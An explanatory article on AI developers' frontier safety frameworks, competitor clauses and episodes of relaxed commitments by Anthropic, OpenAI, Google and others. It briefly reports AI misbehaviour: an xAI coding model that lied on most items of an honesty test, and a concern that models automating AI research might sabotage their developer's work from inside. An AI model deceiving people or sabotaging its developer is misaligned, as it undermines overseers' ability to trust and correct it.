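# Does a rival's lapse excuse an AI developer that relaxes its own safety commitments?

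## What does it mean to relax a safety commitment because a rival did?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, code and analyse across many subjects. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the best known. Since 2023, these three and several others have each published a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Safeguards are measures that reduce a model's risk, such as misuse filters, protection against model theft, monitoring and testing. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework.

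Safeguards take time and money that a developer's competitors may not spend. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. Some frameworks address this risk with a competitor clause, which makes the developer's duties depend on what other developers do. A promise without such a condition is a unilateral commitment, which the developer must keep whatever its competitors do.

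Matching means relaxing one's own safety commitment because a rival has relaxed or broken a similar one, or never made one. Whether the rival's lapse excuses this is partly a factual question about how people react and partly an ethical question about how they should react. Both answers depend on what the developer promised, why it is relaxing the commitment and what the rival actually did.

### How the commitments work

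AI developers' safety commitments began as voluntary promises. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which included security testing before release and protection of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below thresholds they had set in advance.

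Twelve developers had published a safety framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit. All twelve frameworks include measures against misuse of a released model, but only nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so some of these commitments are no longer purely voluntary.

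Most frameworks are based on if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must hold it back until certain safeguards are in place. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through an example about weapons of mass destruction.

The developer starts by setting a capability threshold. In the example, a model crosses it when its advice would give a malicious person with a college education, but no deep expertise, a substantial chance (say, more than 10 percent) of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Nobody can test this directly, so developers mostly give the model easier tasks, such as questions on biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well may be close to it, so a cautious developer acts at that point to leave a margin for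 error.

Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer must reliably prevent determined users from getting the dangerous advice out of the released model. It must also make theft of the weights very unlikely, since anyone who has them can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot yet do both must not deploy the model and may also have to pause further development.

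The possible delay makes the commitment burdensome. A safeguard takes some engineering work even when it is ready on time, but if it is late, the developer can lose its place in the market. The developer cannot know beforehand whether it will be late. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment described reliable refusal of harmful requests as an open problem, with no guarantee of a solution within any particular time.

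A developer can avoid the burden of a safety commitment in several ways. It can rewrite its framework to raise a threshold or weaken a safeguard, invoke a competitor clause already in the text, or release the model in violation of the framework. The last plainly breaks a promise. Invoking a clause complies with the promise as written, though people who never read the clause may still feel cheated. It is harder to say whether a rewrite breaks the promise. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approach if they gave public reasons, but a promise is worth little if its maker can withdraw it as soon as it becomes burdensome.

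### Four reasons to match

Suppose two companies, Lab A and Lab B, have both published the weapons commitment described above, and each has trained a model that crosses the threshold. Lab B releases its model at once, without the filters it had promised. Lab A needs four more months to finish its filters, but decides to release its model without them too. Its managers could defend the decision on any of four grounds.

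They might say that Lab A is punishing Lab B for its breach. Lab A's early release does take away customers that Lab B would otherwise have had to itself for four months. But the penalty is badly aimed, because most of the added danger falls on the public, who broke no promise. Punishment also implies an end, so for this defense to hold, Lab A has to restore its filters once Lab B does.

The argument from competition does not depend on Lab B's promise. Lab A claims that it cannot bear losses that Lab B avoids, in this case four months of sales and perhaps some investors and staff. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a market failure, because the company pays for the precautions while much of the harm from a careless release falls on third parties. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has warned that "race conditions" can drive reckless decisions, as Axios reported in *Safety guardrails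 loosen as AI rivalries grows*. The excuse is stronger when the losses are larger. A lab facing bankruptcy has a better case than one facing a poor quarter, and a lab whose customers would have waited has no case.

Lab A's managers could also argue that their restraint no longer protects anyone, because a would-be attacker can already get the advice from Lab B's model. On this view, Lab A's release adds little marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, here a world in which Lab B's model is already available. The reasoning would be the same if Lab B's unfiltered model had leaked by accident. It does require that the attacker can get Lab B's model, and that the model is about as capable as Lab A's and just as easy to misuse. It also applies only to the danger the two models share. If Lab A's model is also much better at breaking into computer networks, Lab B's release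 doesn't reduce the need for safeguards against that.

The remaining argument is about influence. A careful lab that falls behind loses its say over industry standards, what governments hear, and how companies build the next, more dangerous model. So Lab A relaxes its commitments now to be at the front when its caution will matter more. The Carnegie Endowment shares the worry that responsible developers will keep their commitments while irresponsible ones rush ahead. It suggested that early voluntary commitments could include an "escape clause" for a developer whose less careful rival is close to building a more capable model. This is the hardest of the four arguments to check, because the benefit lies in the future, Lab A is the judge of its own good intentions, and it can always put off its caution until a later model.

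In practice companies make these arguments together, and a company under pressure will probably offer whichever sounds best. The differences between the arguments matter when Lab B changes its behaviour. If Lab B installs its filters after two months, the punishment argument no longer applies, and the competition argument largely fails too, since both labs now bear the cost. The marginal-risk argument also fails, unless Lab B had published its model's weights, in which case copies remain in circulation and Lab B cannot restore the old baseline. The influence argument may well still hold, because Lab A can say that it still has two months to catch up. A developer that is sincere about its reasons could therefore state in advance what would make it return to its promise.

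### Breach, silence and suspicion

In the example, Lab B made a promise and broke it. Lab A might make the same decision even if Lab B had never promised anything, or had done nothing yet and Lab A only expected it to be careless.

Many rivals never made the promise. By December 2025, twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments, but METR counted only twelve frameworks. These rivals can be hard to distinguish from those that broke a promise. A company that signed in Seoul and then published nothing has broken its promise to publish, but it never promised any particular safeguard.

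An expected lapse is the least reliable trigger, since Lab A may be wrong about Lab B. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that expectations about competitors may be enough to encourage earlier deployment, less evaluation or acceptance of greater uncertainty. If Lab B suspects the same of Lab A, both may drop filters that each would have kept had it trusted the other. One promise in Anthropic's 2026 policy depends on a related belief, though one about how close competitors are rather than how careless they are. According to the text reproduced in *Silent Revision* (2026), Anthropic undertakes to delay a dangerous model only for as long as it believes that it has a significant lead.

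Competition and influence can be reasons to relax a commitment after any of these triggers. Marginal risk can be a reason only if the rival's model exists or soon will. Punishment can be a reason only if the rival has broken a promise, because Lab A cannot punish Lab B for breaking a promise that Lab B never made or has not yet broken. Of these reasons, only punishment is retaliation in the strict sense.

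International law draws a similar line for states. Under the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), an injured state may take countermeasures only against a state responsible for a wrongful act, and only to induce that state to comply. It may suspend only obligations it owes to the wrongdoer, and as far as possible in a way that lets it resume them later. These rules do not govern companies, but Lab A would have trouble meeting them by analogy even after a real breach, because it made its promise to the public and not to Lab B.

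*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors or make safeguards conditional on competitors' behaviour. Neither kind of clause requires a competitor to have broken a promise, so these clauses mostly have little to do with retaliation. Some researchers fear that they will let standards fall across the industry over time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has replied that fixed thresholds could disadvantage developers whose competitors proceed with weaker safeguards.

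### What an excuse is worth, and to whom

Reciprocity means answering cooperation with cooperation and breach with breach. The encyclopedia article *Reciprocity* (1998) adds that the response should be proportionate, whether it returns a harm or a benefit. It notes that philosophers disagree about how to measure proportion and whether reciprocity is a basic moral principle. People who believe in reciprocity may judge Lab A more gently than if Lab B had kept its word.

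To see how much more gently, we need to know what Lab A would have lost otherwise. An audience cost is the support that a leader or organisation loses for breaking its word, beyond what people think of the action itself. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled international crises in which leaders lose support for backing down, and lose more the longer the public confrontation has gone on. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, gave the first direct evidence of audience costs, using experiments within opinion surveys, and found them across a wide range of conditions. Both works are about governments that make threats, so applying them to companies' safety policies is an extrapolation.

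The license effect is how much a rival's earlier breach reduces disapproval of a developer's own breach. Some invented survey figures show how it differs from the audience cost. They give the share of people who disapprove when Lab A releases its model without filters.

| | Lab B kept its promise | Lab B broke its promise first |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A had promised filters | 60% | 45% |
| Lab A had promised nothing | 40% | 35% |

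While Lab B keeps its promise, Lab A's audience cost is 20 points (60 against 40). The license effect is 15 points (60 against 45). Five of those points would appear even if Lab A had promised nothing (40 against 35), which suggests that people find the release itself less objectionable once Lab B's model is out. The other 10 points reflect a softer view of the broken promise, which halves the audience cost from 20 points to 10. An experiment that covered only the top row could not separate these two effects. The license effect could also be negative, because people who had counted on Lab A as the last careful company might be angrier with it than if Lab B had kept its promise.

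Disapproval matters to a developer only if it comes from somebody who can act on it. Members of the public can press politicians for stricter laws, employees can resign or speak out, and customers can switch to another company. Regulators can investigate and impose penalties where a statute allows it, and courts can enforce any legal duties created by a company's published statements. These five audiences need not agree. A customer who wanted Lab A's model four months sooner may not mind the missing filters, while an engineer who joined Lab A because of its promise may mind a great deal, whatever Lab B did. A court may not consider Lab B's conduct at all if it finds that the promise never legally bound Lab A.

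## What do developers' policies allow when a rival is less careful?

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) counted thirteen developers with a safety framework in October 2025; METR counted twelve that December. At least six of the thirteen (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) measure their own risk against competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. A developer that invokes a clause of this kind is still keeping its promise as written, so it matters what each clause allows.

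### Anthropic's exceptions before 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The policy's example, which Williams and colleagues quote, was a clearly bad actor scaling up its AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped. AI also had to be useful in stopping it, and Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments. This reasoning is closer to self-defense than to concern about market share, and the exception would not have covered a rival that skipped its filters to gain a few months of sales.

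In October 2024 Anthropic adopted a much broader clause, which it kept in its May 2025 revision. The clause applied if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic "might decide to lower" its required safeguards, because its models would add only a small amount of risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

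This is a marginal-risk argument with few limits. The clause set no standard of proof, so Anthropic could have acted on a forecast of what a rival was about to do. It also set no minimum level of safeguards, so Anthropic could in principle have ended up with weaker safeguards than the rival it was responding to. The main constraint was political, since using the clause would have required Anthropic to tell the public how dangerous AI had become and to lobby for laws that would bind Anthropic too.

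The clause was an exception to a fixed standard. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels, and it repeated the promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The standard did not depend on what competitors did, so it applied even if Anthropic did not know how careful they were.

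### Anthropic's conditional standard

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic now separates its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever other companies do, from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. It feared that if careful developers paused, careless ones would set the pace of development, though it said this had not yet happened.

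The unconditional plans are stronger for some dangers than for others. For models that could help people with a basic technical education make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, including classifiers that screen for dangerous requests and answers. For AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan for that stage includes ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development and tests of its models' behaviour, but Anthropic does not guarantee how safe the result will be.

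Appendix A of the policy describes when Anthropic will go further because of what competitors do. Two of its three scenarios concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

Anthropic accepts the strictest duty when it is clearly in the lead, meaning that it has or is about to have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It will then require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument. The duty starts only when there is clear evidence, but it ends once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

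Anthropic also promises to delay if its competitors have strong safety measures. This promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can assess it, and hold back its own models until it does. The promise does not apply if even one competitor at the frontier is careless.

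In the remaining scenario, "general upleveling", a competitor adopts a significantly better individual safeguard. If Anthropic could do the same at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but it does not promise to delay any model in the meantime.

Neither of the duties to delay applies in a close race against a careless rival, though none of this gives Anthropic permission to lower its safeguards. The 2024 clause let Anthropic make an exception in this situation. Under the 2026 policy it doesn't need one, because there is no longer a fixed standard.

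The change also affects what Anthropic must do when it knows little about its rivals' safeguards. Before 2026, it still had to meet its own standard. Now the stricter duties usually don't take effect, because they depend on clear or strong evidence about competitors. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack enough information to tell whether a scenario applies, and says it will use its best judgment.

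Still, one argument for the design is that a careful rival gains by making its safety measures visible, because Anthropic can then be obliged to match them. Anthropic hopes that commitments like these will help companies avoid an "inadvertent" race to the bottom, driven by mistaken suspicion. Such commitments can't do much about a rival that really is careless.

### Do Anthropic's conditions hold now?

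The latest text is version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8. Under this policy, a model is highly capable if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles its pace, plausibly because of automation, and the trend is likely to accelerate further. In the policy's example, effective scale, which combines computing power with more efficient algorithms, increases ninefold in a normal year. At double the pace, it would increase ninefold twice in a year, for an 81-fold increase.

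The July revision also made clear that a constant pace of progress does not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI tools. So Anthropic can change when its duties towards competitors begin without editing Appendix A.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, just short of the required 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July 15. On November 10 Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had now met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It was still evaluating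 the implications.

Meeting the threshold would require Anthropic to delay only if it also concluded that it was clearly ahead, or that all its closest competitors were careful. The filing, as Zinner notes, does not identify the future models or specify when Anthropic expects them.

Anthropic can always do more than Appendix A requires. In version 3.1 of its policy, published in April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could pause development even when the policy did not require it. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls the company's recent steps "voluntary and unilateral", which suggests that he does not think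 Appendix A requires them.

Anthropic has also kept a disclosure rule for marginal-risk arguments. It publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. If it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, the report must compare Anthropic's capabilities and safeguards with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

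### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

OpenAI kept a fixed standard and wrote a narrower exception. Its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, such as the risk that a novice makes a known biological weapon. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI must sufficiently minimize the risk before it deploys a High model, and must have safeguards even while developing a Critical one.

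OpenAI's policy makes an exception when a rival develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in the same area of capability.

Even then, OpenAI must conclude that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

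The last condition prevents one kind of downward spiral. If safeguards could be scored out of ten, with OpenAI at eight and a rival at four, OpenAI could go down to five. A rival with the same clause could not then cite OpenAI's five as a reason to go below four, because OpenAI would still be more careful. The decline would resume only if the rival lowered its safeguards for some other reason. But the minimum is relative to the rival's safeguards, so if the rival has almost none, this condition alone requires very little.

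Williams and colleagues doubt that a company could reliably establish the facts that such a clause depends on. Developers have trouble assessing even their own models. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections without having determined whether the model required them. A rival's published test results may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different methods. The rival may also keep some safeguards secret, and an outsider who tests the finished model might not detect them. The companies' frameworks do not explain how they would handle these problems.

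These difficulties should make OpenAI's clause hard to use, since OpenAI must confirm the facts before it lowers any safeguards. That protection depends on OpenAI being strict with itself. The framework doesn't define "rigorously" or "meaningfully", and competitive pressure could bias OpenAI's judgment. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The clause does not require an outside body to agree.

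Williams and colleagues also point out that this use of comparison is unusual. Other industries compare new systems with existing ones, but European transport regulators, for example, do so to set a minimum, requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art. An airline would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had more passenger deaths.

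OpenAI's framework also allows a similar result in a less conspicuous way. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it must consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", based on competitors' dangerous models and any public evidence of how well they are protected. The conditions in the marginal-risk clause do not apply here, because this is part of a model's ordinary review. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major deployment decisions, but it may summarize or redact them. A competitor's carelessness could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered them.

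It is unclear whether the 2025 clause will survive OpenAI's current rewrite of the framework. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported the rewrite on August 18, after OpenAI's Astra model came close to the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, posted the same day, cited preliminary evidence that Astra might meet that threshold. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it did, still judging the model by the Preparedness Framework. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for its new training practices. Whether the clause survives matters more now that Astra has reached the Critical level, because the clause covers Critical models as well as High ones.

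### Google DeepMind and the others

Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, did not compare the company's risk with competitors'. Under the second, from February 2025, the company's adoption of its own protocols could depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In one respect this was the broadest condition of all, because a general failure to adopt similar protocols could be enough to trigger it, even if no rival had built a dangerous model.

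Google DeepMind removed that line in September 2025, but Williams and colleagues found that some of the reasoning remained. The company still argued that certain safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry applies them. It also said it might adjust its recommended security levels, which concern protection of a model's weights, if a model's capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. The argument about social value explains the company's reasoning but does not by itself release it from any commitment. The passage on security levels does allow the company to change what it does, but only on security.

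Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reached the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. If a rival's model already made the scenario possible, Meta's might never cross the threshold. The safeguards tied to the threshold would then not apply, so Meta would not need to relax them or announce an exception. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies this test in practice.

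Under Microsoft's framework, also from February 2025, the company was to consider how much a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Under Amazon's, from the same month, the test was whether a model gives material help beyond existing tools and public research, which might or might not include competitors' models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also had a framework, but it was not among the six that the researchers identified.

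The clauses of the three leading developers compare as follows.

| Policy | What the rival must do | Proof required | Limit on lowering safeguards | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Recklessly bring a global catastrophe close | Not specified | None stated | Consult governments |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Not specified | None stated | Acknowledge overall risk and urge US regulation |
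| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Be careless and close behind or ahead, so that the duties to delay do not apply | None to avoid the duties; clear or strong evidence to start them | Anthropic's unconditional plans | Compare itself with competitors if it relies on marginal risk |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Develop or release a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation | Stay above the rival and do not meaningfully increase overall risk | Announce the change and share supporting information |
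| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Fail to adopt similar protocols | Not specified | None stated | Not specified |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Offer a similar public model with weaker security | Not specified | Applies to security levels only | Not specified |

Suppose that the weapons in question are biological, and that Lab A is still four months from finishing its filters when Lab B releases its model without any. Under Anthropic's 2024 clause, Lab A could release its model without filters too, provided that it acknowledged the danger and lobbied for regulation. Under OpenAI's clause, Lab A would need at least some filters, because it must stay more protective than Lab B, and it would have to show that its release did not meaningfully add to the danger.

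Anthropic's 2026 policy is the strictest of the three in this case. Its plans for protecting against known biological weapons do not depend on competitors, so Lab A would have to wait. If both models could instead automate AI research, and Lab B were just as close to the frontier and just as careless, Lab A would have no duty to delay under the 2026 policy. Under OpenAI's policy, it would still have to satisfy every condition before lowering its safeguards.

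### Has any developer used its clause?

No developer appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause. OpenAI's silence is fairly good evidence that it has not used its clause, which requires a public acknowledgement. Anthropic said in February and July 2026 that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while careless ones continue, had not yet arisen. Its August 2026 Risk Report also judged the catastrophic risk from automated AI research to be low, and METR agreed. A developer that considers a risk low does not need to argue that its rivals would create the risk anyway.

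Silence is much weaker evidence about the other companies. If Meta rated its model below the critical threshold because of a rival's model, outsiders might see only the rating, not the reason for it. They might also not see whether a rival's model had affected Microsoft's and Amazon's comparisons with existing tools, or the baseline that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers in its ordinary reviews.

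Anthropic never publicly invoked its 2024 clause before it rewrote its framework in February 2026. Using the clause would have required it to identify another developer that was crossing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But Anthropic needed only its board's approval, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to replace the fixed standard altogether.

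## Which commitments have been relaxed, and had a rival moved first?

Developers that relaxed a commitment have mostly either rewritten it, as Anthropic did, or failed to carry it out on time. Seven well-known episodes between January 2024 and February 2026 give some idea of how often a rival had moved first and whether the developer gave that as its reason.

### Military and weapons pledges

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies explicitly banned "military and warfare" uses of its models. That month, OpenAI replaced its list of prohibited uses with a shorter set of general rules. Customers still could not use the models to develop weapons or harm people, but the general ban on military use was gone. OpenAI said it wanted rules that were easier to remember and apply, and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency,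 to help secure open-source software.

When OpenAI relaxed its ban, no major competitor had given up a similar one. Google still had its own pledge against weapons work. Microsoft sold technology to the US military, but it had never promised not to. OpenAI could have argued that its ban was sending contracts to companies without one, but it did not mention competitors.

Google pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Its employees had been protesting against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyse drone footage. In February 2025 Google deleted the whole list of applications it would not pursue. Its new principles instead promise human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, described a global competition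 for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together to support national security.

By then other companies had moved. OpenAI had dropped its ban on military use a year earlier, and in November 2024 Meta had opened its Llama models to US defense agencies and contractors, although its terms still barred military use by others. Neither had relaxed quite the same promise as Google. OpenAI, for example, still barred customers from developing weapons. Google's explanation also cited competition between countries, not companies. China had never made Google's promise, so it could not have broken it. Google could have given the same explanation even if OpenAI and Meta had kept their bans.

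### Models released before their safety reports

In the 2023 White House commitments, Google and OpenAI promised to publish a report on the safety tests and limitations of each significant new model. xAI was not among the original signatories, but it signed the Seoul commitments, which call for openness about how a company assesses its models' risks. Developers usually publish this information in a document called a system card or model card. The card is most useful on the day of release, because after that the public is already exposed to any problem the tests found.

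Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March 2025 without a model card. It called the release experimental and said a card would follow when the model became generally available, but within days it opened the model to all users of its Gemini app. Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, notes that Google took weeks to publish a safety report and that the first version gave few details.

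OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a separate system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. This argument has some basis in the White House text, which covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier. GPT-4.1 was arguably behind the frontier when it was released, but it was well past the frontier of July 2023, when OpenAI made the promise.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, published a card about six weeks later and gave no official reason for the delay. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI criticised it publicly, even though OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a card three months earlier.

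In all three cases a rival had already done something similar. In February 2025, OpenAI launched its deep research tool about three weeks before publishing the system card, and xAI released Grok 3 without one. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1, Google had still not published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By July, xAI could have cited both OpenAI and Google.

None of them did so. Google and OpenAI argued instead that their promises did not yet apply, or did not apply at all, to the model in question. A company that takes this position doesn't need an excuse. The dates alone don't show whether the companies copied one another or all hurried for the same commercial reasons. xAI probably wasn't copying Google or OpenAI, because it had left out the report for Grok 3 before they released their models.

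### Anthropic's security standard

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter protections at higher levels. On May 14, 2025, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard for protecting model weights from theft. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3.

The only insiders the standard had previously excluded were highly sophisticated ones whom a foreign state had compromised. The new text also excluded "sophisticated insiders" in general, meaning employees with privileged access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic called this a minor revision.

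In the policy's list of changes, Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two dangers that called for ASL-3. It argued that chemical and biological weapons become a serious risk when many people can use an unprotected model, and that a way around the filters is more likely to cause this than a theft. Few employees could steal the weights anyway. Anthropic was mainly worried that models that automate AI research might sabotage its work from inside the company, which would not require anyone to steal them.

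Critics doubted that the change was minor. They pointed out that privileged access might cover a large share of the technical staff, and that criminals often break into a company through an employee's account. The timing also made them suspect that Anthropic could not meet the old standard. The company may have met it with temporary measures, but outsiders could not check.

Anthropic's security seems to have improved that month, even as the company promised less. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out at that speed, which would give Anthropic more time to notice.

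Anthropic had also dropped its 2023 promise to define ASL-4, the next level up, by the time it reached ASL-3. In its list of changes for March 2025, Anthropic said it had decided not to keep a commitment of this kind because dangerous capabilities do not naturally come in discrete levels. When Lovely asked about the original promise, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and said that Anthropic had a defined process for changes, including board approval.

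Anthropic defended both changes on technical grounds, which would be equally good or bad if it had no rivals. It did not mention competitors in either case, though it could have argued that its standard was unusually demanding, since most of them had promised weaker security to begin with.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic withdrew a much more important promise in February 2026. In its 2023 policy, the company had committed to pause training or delay releases whenever its ability to build more capable models exceeded its ability to protect them.

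The February rewrite of Anthropic's RSP relaxed commitments to future safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves. It did not weaken any safeguard already in place, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

The main reason Anthropic gave was a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but nobody gains by holding back alone. Catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. Anthropic argued that if one paused and the others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The result "could" be a less safe world.

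Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same point more bluntly in a *TIME* interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. He said the company did not feel it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". He also denied that Anthropic was making a U-turn.

The remark was conditional, though many people took it as a complaint about what competitors had done. Anthropic wrote in the policy itself that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. So it did not claim to be responding to a rival's breach. It combined the arguments from competition and influence, and based both on a forecast.

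This is odd, because Anthropic could have cited real lapses. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes three from the preceding months:

- In August 2025 xAI promised not to release any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. About a week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI said that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.
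- In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with High capability in cybersecurity. It acknowledged in its safety report that its measures against the model acting on its own aims might not appear to meet the standard in its framework. OpenAI called the wording of the framework ambiguous, which some outside analysts disputed.
- The same month Google released a new version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, against 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework required a new evaluation after any material improvement. Google at first told the Midas Project, the watchdog group behind the article, that its tests of the older model covered the new version. It later said that it had run additional ones.

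None of the three companies had openly withdrawn a promise to pause. OpenAI and Google DeepMind added competitor clauses to their frameworks in 2025, but Anthropic had adopted a broad one in 2024.

These lapses are also unlikely to have caused the rewrite. In an account reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic employee Drake Thomas said that staff had wide access to early discussions of something like the new policy in January 2025. That was before any of the three lapses and the late safety reports of that spring. The board approved the final text only shortly before publication, so the lapses could still have made the decision easier.

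Anthropic also gave other reasons for the rewrite. Its announcement describes a "zone of ambiguity", in which Anthropic could no longer show that a model was safe but could not show that it was dangerous. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests. The company supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. With evidence this weak, Anthropic found it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act.

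Anthropic also wrote that the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation, and that the old policy might have been impossible to meet at higher levels. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that no company could yet meet SL5, RAND's highest security standard, and that meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, gave honesty as another reason for the change. Under the old rules, a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic into a very damaging slowdown. In a passage Gallagher quotes, Karnofsky described the resulting "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe that this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments.

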